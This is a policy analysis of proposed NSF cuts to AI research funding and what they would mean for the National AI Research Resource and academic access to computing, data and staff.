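NSF now puts its FY2025 AI spending at $965.18 million. The same $655 million that was a 3 percent increase over FY2024 is therefore a 32 percent cut from FY2025. By that measure, the White House has abandoned its early position that AI funding should stay at current levels.

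The FY2025 figure is surprisingly high, 52 percent above FY2024's. NSF's overall appropriation was flat, so the increase of more than $300 million probably came partly from moving money toward AI and partly from counting more existing work as AI. More scientists now use AI in ordinary research, and both they and NSF have good reason to describe a project as AI when the White House is protecting little else. If much of the increase is relabeling, the actual cut to AI research would be smaller than 32 percent.

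In this request, NSF also backed moving the NAIRR beyond the pilot stage. NSF says the AI money would support shared computing and data prepared for AI, among other things. As in the first request, the NAIRR has the administration's support but would operate within a much smaller agency. NSF would also close its social science directorate, which took the largest percentage cut in FY2026.

Congress has again been more generous than the White House:

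| NSF total | White House request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2026 | $3.90bn | $7.0bn | $9.0bn | $8.75bn |
| FY2027 | $3.96bn, plus $0.9bn for a ship | $7.0bn | modest increase on $8.75bn | undecided |

The House committee approved its bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28 (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). The bill would give NSF $7.0 billion, a 20 percent cut. The Senate committee, which Republicans also control, did not publish its draft until November 12. The draft proposed a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

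The year before, the final figure was seven-eighths of the way from the House's number to the Senate's. A similar compromise this time would give NSF a little over $8.5 billion. That is only one precedent, but a cut of more than half looks very unlikely to become law.

FY2027 began on October 1 without a full-year appropriation, so a stopgap law is funding NSF until December 11. Such laws usually keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level. They also make it harder for an agency to commit to anything new, because it doesn't yet know its budget for the full year.

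The wording of the final law may matter as much as the total, given how little the 5 percent limit achieved. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, warns that protective language is still unsettled and that without it the administration can keep delaying and redirecting research money. The stopgap law contains one such protection. It is the basis for blocking a new White House budget office rule on federal grants, according to *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), a policy bulletin from the physics institute AIP. Unless Congress extends or replaces that provision, the block could lapse along with the funding on December 11.

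## Would the cuts undermine academic access to computing and data?

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing on January 14, 2026 that AI was "the one area" where the administration had kept its proposed funding consistent while shrinking the rest of the budget, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). But the FY2027 request includes substantial cuts even to programs in AI and quantum science, Agarwal writes in *White House Once Again Proposes Massive Cuts to Scientific Research and Education* for the Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities.

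Kratsios and AAU were both right, but about different requests. Kratsios was speaking about the FY2026 request, which put the AI figure slightly above FY2024. AAU was responding to the next request, which repeated that figure after NSF's AI spending had risen by half. But protecting the AI total wouldn't guarantee academics any computing. They also need grants to pay the people who use the machines, federal funding for the machines and data, and continued donations.

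### How little computing academics have

There is little recent evidence on what computing resources academics have. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an article for an arm of the Computing Research Association, cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The article doesn't give the sample size. The GPU figure is consistent with the one to eight chips in the Stanford report, though both may come from the same survey.

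Even rich universities have far less computing power than AI companies. In the same week in 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 H100 chips and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90 percent of that year's notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI found none that came from academia.

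The gap now extends to using AI as well as training it. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, the $30 million a year that Congress set aside for the NAIRR pilot would cover about 50 researchers for 250 working days. The $1,335 a month in the model request for GPT-4o access would cover the median OpenAI researcher for a little over half a day. List prices probably overstate what this use costs OpenAI, but a university without a discount would pay them.

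### People to use the machines

An allocation covers computing time but not salaries, so a team that loses its grant may have nobody left to run the experiments. Representative Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, made a broader argument to Kratsios in January, saying "We can't lead in AI by building faster and training slower" and citing cuts to research, training and data infrastructure.

Grants appear to be getting harder to win. According to Allen and Taufer, NSF's total funding held steady in FY2025, but the number of new grants fell by about 20 percent and the share of proposals that won funding fell from 26 to 19 percent. If both figures cover the same proposals, researchers also submitted about 9 percent more of them. NSF can make fewer grants from the same budget by making each one larger or by paying several years of a grant up front. Researchers who win grants may therefore be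 no worse off, but those who don't still lack the money to pay a student.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that computing was not their main constraint. *Resource Democratization*, which draws on more than 500 responses and may report the same survey, found more concern about talent and data than about computing, with few differences between academia and industry. Skeptics of the NAIRR could cite these findings, but the findings also make cuts to research grants look worse, since grants help pay for talent. The responses are several years old, and AI research now needs far more computing, so a new survey might rank the problems differently.

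Support staff are scarce too. Experts at the roundtables for *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) complained that industry "poached" skilled computing staff, leaving some departments reliant on one person. At the January hearing, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said NSF had lost over a third of its staff. Kratsios replied that agencies should "right size" themselves for their legal duties. That same day, Apon told researchers that NSF's computing office would stay together in the agency's reorganization but its operations and support staff would change.

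The White House responds that it is moving grant money toward AI. In July 2026 Kratsios pledged $5 billion for AI in science, covering research awards, datasets and facilities. But *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money comes from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that federal research funding as a whole is set to decline in 2027. Much of the pledge therefore looks like a transfer from other research. A machine learning group could benefit, but a chemist who uses the NAIRR for one part of a larger project would probably have to win an AI grant to keep the team together.

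The number of NAIRR projects has kept growing so far, which suggests there is no sudden shortage of people to use it. This evidence is weak because grants usually last several years, so many students whose funding began before 2025 are still at work. Researchers who can no longer afford their own chips also have more reason to apply.

### Federal machines and data

The FY2026 request would have cut the NSF budget line for shared computing by more than half. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026), which NSF commissioned, warns that the number of researchers using shared computing and the price of hardware are already rising faster than public investment. Even level funding would therefore buy each user less every year.

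Allen and Taufer note that NSF's award for ACCESS, the older program that shares machines with the NAIRR, ends in 2027. NSF has to decide what comes next without knowing its own budget.

Much of the NAIRR's data comes from other agencies, and the White House wants to cut their budgets too. According to AAU, the FY2027 request would cut NASA's science budget by 46 percent and the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which helps run the NAIRR's secure computing, by 12 percent. Keeping an archive online costs far less than flying a satellite, so researchers would probably keep most of the datasets they have now, but they would lose some of the new ones.

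Defenders of the administration's approach can point to other sources of computing. Representative Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, noted in January that the Department of Energy's laboratories host three of the world's fastest supercomputers. The department already supplies machines to the NAIRR, and the FY2027 request would cut its Office of Science by 13.5 percent, much less than the proposed cut to NSF. But these machines already have other users, and nobody has promised the NAIRR a larger share of their computing time.

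Private companies have far more money. Investors put about $194 billion of venture capital into US AI companies in 2025, according to Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. But little of the resulting capacity is available to academics. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, a commentary from July 2025, explains why:

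1. A company that wants to build a large GPU cluster first gets a commitment of at least three years from a big AI lab.
2. It uses that commitment to borrow the money for the chips, the energy and the site.
3. When the cluster opens, there is almost never any capacity left for a university lab.

Academics can rent smaller amounts of computing from the public cloud. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes this as attractive for short bursts of heavy use, but finds that the cloud tends to be "prohibitively expensive" for leading-edge research. Companies could therefore supply the computing if someone other than the academics paid for it.

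States, philanthropies and universities could pay for academic computing, and some do. Harvard bought 384 H100s in 2023, and NSF's regional hubs depend on this kind of money. But it would mostly help places that are already well funded. Allen and Taufer looked at 146 R1 universities, the top tier for research activity. In states covered by EPSCoR, NSF's program for places that have won little research money, the median university spent $6.1 million on computing research, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere.

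That advantage persists on national machines too. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities made up about 71 percent of users and used roughly three-quarters of computing time. But a small college can at least apply for time on a national machine, which it usually can't do with Harvard's.

At $7 million a year, the NAIRR Operations Center could survive almost any budget Congress is likely to pass, so the portal and help desk are probably safe. But that offers little assurance about computing, because the NAIRR could keep its name, website and staff while the machines aged and researchers waited longer to use them.

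The best reason to doubt that the cuts would undermine academic access is that Congress will probably reject most of them. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) argues that NSF's standing in the executive branch has collapsed but that the appropriations committees "never stopped defending it". The NAIRR itself has support from both parties. In January Obernolte, the Republican behind the CREATE AI Act, praised the AI Action Plan for continuing the NAIRR. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, Lofgren (2026) wrote that the bill had been "ready for the finish line" in the last Congress.

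This makes the worst case for the machines unlikely but doesn't guarantee that NSF will spend what Congress provides. In July, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants. Kovac reports that Kratsios wasn't aware of the details and said NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds.

### Dependence on donors

If public machines become scarcer, the NAIRR will lean more on donated computing, some of which was already on pause in September 2025.

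Donors can also restrict how their gifts are used, and OpenAI and Anthropic both limited theirs to certain subjects. These limits don't show that either company has rejected a project because of its likely conclusions. Still, a researcher who wants to show that a company's product is dangerous may not want to ask that company for computing time. Applicants can stay hidden from private partners only if they use government resources alone, so cutting the government machines would make that protection less useful.

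Some of this research matters to the White House too. In January, Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked Kratsios about the risks of AI systems that improve themselves. Kratsios opposed regulating "hypothetical harms" but said that federally funded research could make a big difference. AI companies have a stake in the answers, so it helps if researchers can study these risks with public computing.

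NSF presents its reliance on partners as a strength. It says the NAIRR fills a gap that neither the private sector nor government can fill alone, because it supports risky early research long before there is a market for it. The National Academies' study also recommends more partnerships with vendors and other agencies.

Public money can also attract private money. NSF is contributing $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million to an open-model project at the Allen Institute for AI, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for the January hearing. But if companies give because NSF gives, a cut to NSF could reduce donations when the NAIRR most needs them. Companies have other reasons to give, such as training future customers and employees, so donations probably wouldn't stop, but they seem unlikely to rise enough to replace the lost federal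 money.

### Does the NAIRR mainly help the cloud companies?

Some critics opposed the NAIRR before it existed. AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two organizations that study the social effects of technology, urged the NAIRR Task Force to recommend against shared computing altogether. They argued that recent progress in AI came mainly from computing power and data that a handful of companies control. In their view, no independent institution could build a large enough alternative in the short or medium term, so the NAIRR would have to license its infrastructure from those companies. They warned that public money would then strengthen the firms the program was supposed to counterbalance and make them harder to regulate.

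AI Now Institute and Data & Society also thought the plan defined AI research too narrowly. Scholars in law, history and anthropology study how AI affects people, and few of them need a GPU cluster. The two organizations wanted the money to go to such research and to scholarships for underrepresented students. They also wanted the task force to recommend pausing the NAIRR until somebody had solved the privacy problems of using government data.

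The Biden White House defended the national resource in *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022), which described a federated collection of public and private resources with privacy protections. It argued that "it matters who is doing the AI research" if the country wants to avoid unintended harm. FedScoop reported that IBM recommended a "federated, hybrid cloud approach", a mix of commercial clouds and privately run machines, so that researchers from organizations of all sizes could take part. More recently, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the CREATE AI Act "democratizes" AI by giving students, researchers and entrepreneurs the tools to work on it, MacKenzie reported in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*.

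Some of the defenders had something to gain. IBM sells cloud services, and Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), an early blueprint, discloses that Stanford lobbied Congress for the law that created the task force.

Public supercomputers are still the core of the NAIRR pilot, so AI Now and Data & Society have been mostly wrong so far in predicting that it would rely on commercial clouds. They were right that it would depend on large companies in some way, since NVIDIA makes the chips in the newest public machines and is also a large donor. The proposed cuts would bring the NAIRR closer to what they feared, because with fewer public machines it would have to rely more on commercial clouds. The budget requests would also cut the social research that the two groups preferred, so the savings would not go there.

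### Is it too small to matter?

The NAIRR may be unable to close the gap with industry, whatever happens to its budget. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, says unequal access to computing is a main driver of the divide in AI research. It predicts that efforts to widen access will help but won't meaningfully narrow the divide, and it finds little evidence about what would narrow it.

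That is clearly right for training the largest models. A program that could pay for 50 OpenAI researchers' daily AI use will not compete with OpenAI. But most academics aren't trying to, and the NAIRR can still change what they can do. The 50,000 A100-hours in the model request would take about 17 months on four of those chips running continuously. With an allocation on a large machine, a team could finish in weeks.

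Studies of published papers don't settle how much access to computing improves research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI, and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing tended to have more citations, perhaps partly because successful groups attract both computing resources and readers. The amount of computing was not strongly related to whether the authors worked in academia or industry. A likely reason is that academics without enough computing never wrote such papers, while companies kept some of their largest projects private.

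*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences. This is compatible with the correlation in the earlier study, since more computing may let a team attempt a study without making it a good one. A budget cut would change researchers' access to computing, but neither study followed researchers who gained or lost access.

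### Separating proposed cuts from enacted ones

A proposed cut can do harm even if Congress rejects it. Departments that expect less money may admit fewer doctoral students, and young researchers may leave for industry. In January, three months before the second request appeared, Whitesides feared "another catastrophic presidential budget."

A study could measure that effect in the months when the cut was only a proposal, between the first request in May 2025 and the spending law of January 2026. It would compare departments that rely heavily on NSF with similar ones that get their money elsewhere. NSF was also canceling grants and losing staff in 2025, so the study would have to exclude teams that lost grants or analyze them separately.

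Measuring actual losses is easier in principle. Researchers could match teams whose grants NSF canceled or delayed with similar teams that kept theirs, then track how many GPU-hours each requested, received and used. NSF and the computing centers should have most of the records.

No study appears to have made either comparison. Allen and Taufer, who are worried about the trend, call for surveys, interviews and workshops to find out whether it holds across the field, and say there is little systematic data on regional and mainly undergraduate institutions. The fall in new grants they report is the closest thing to a measured effect. NSF's total funding held steady that year, so an enacted cut can't explain the fall. The proposed cut might, but so might the canceled grants, the loss of staff or a shift toward larger awards.
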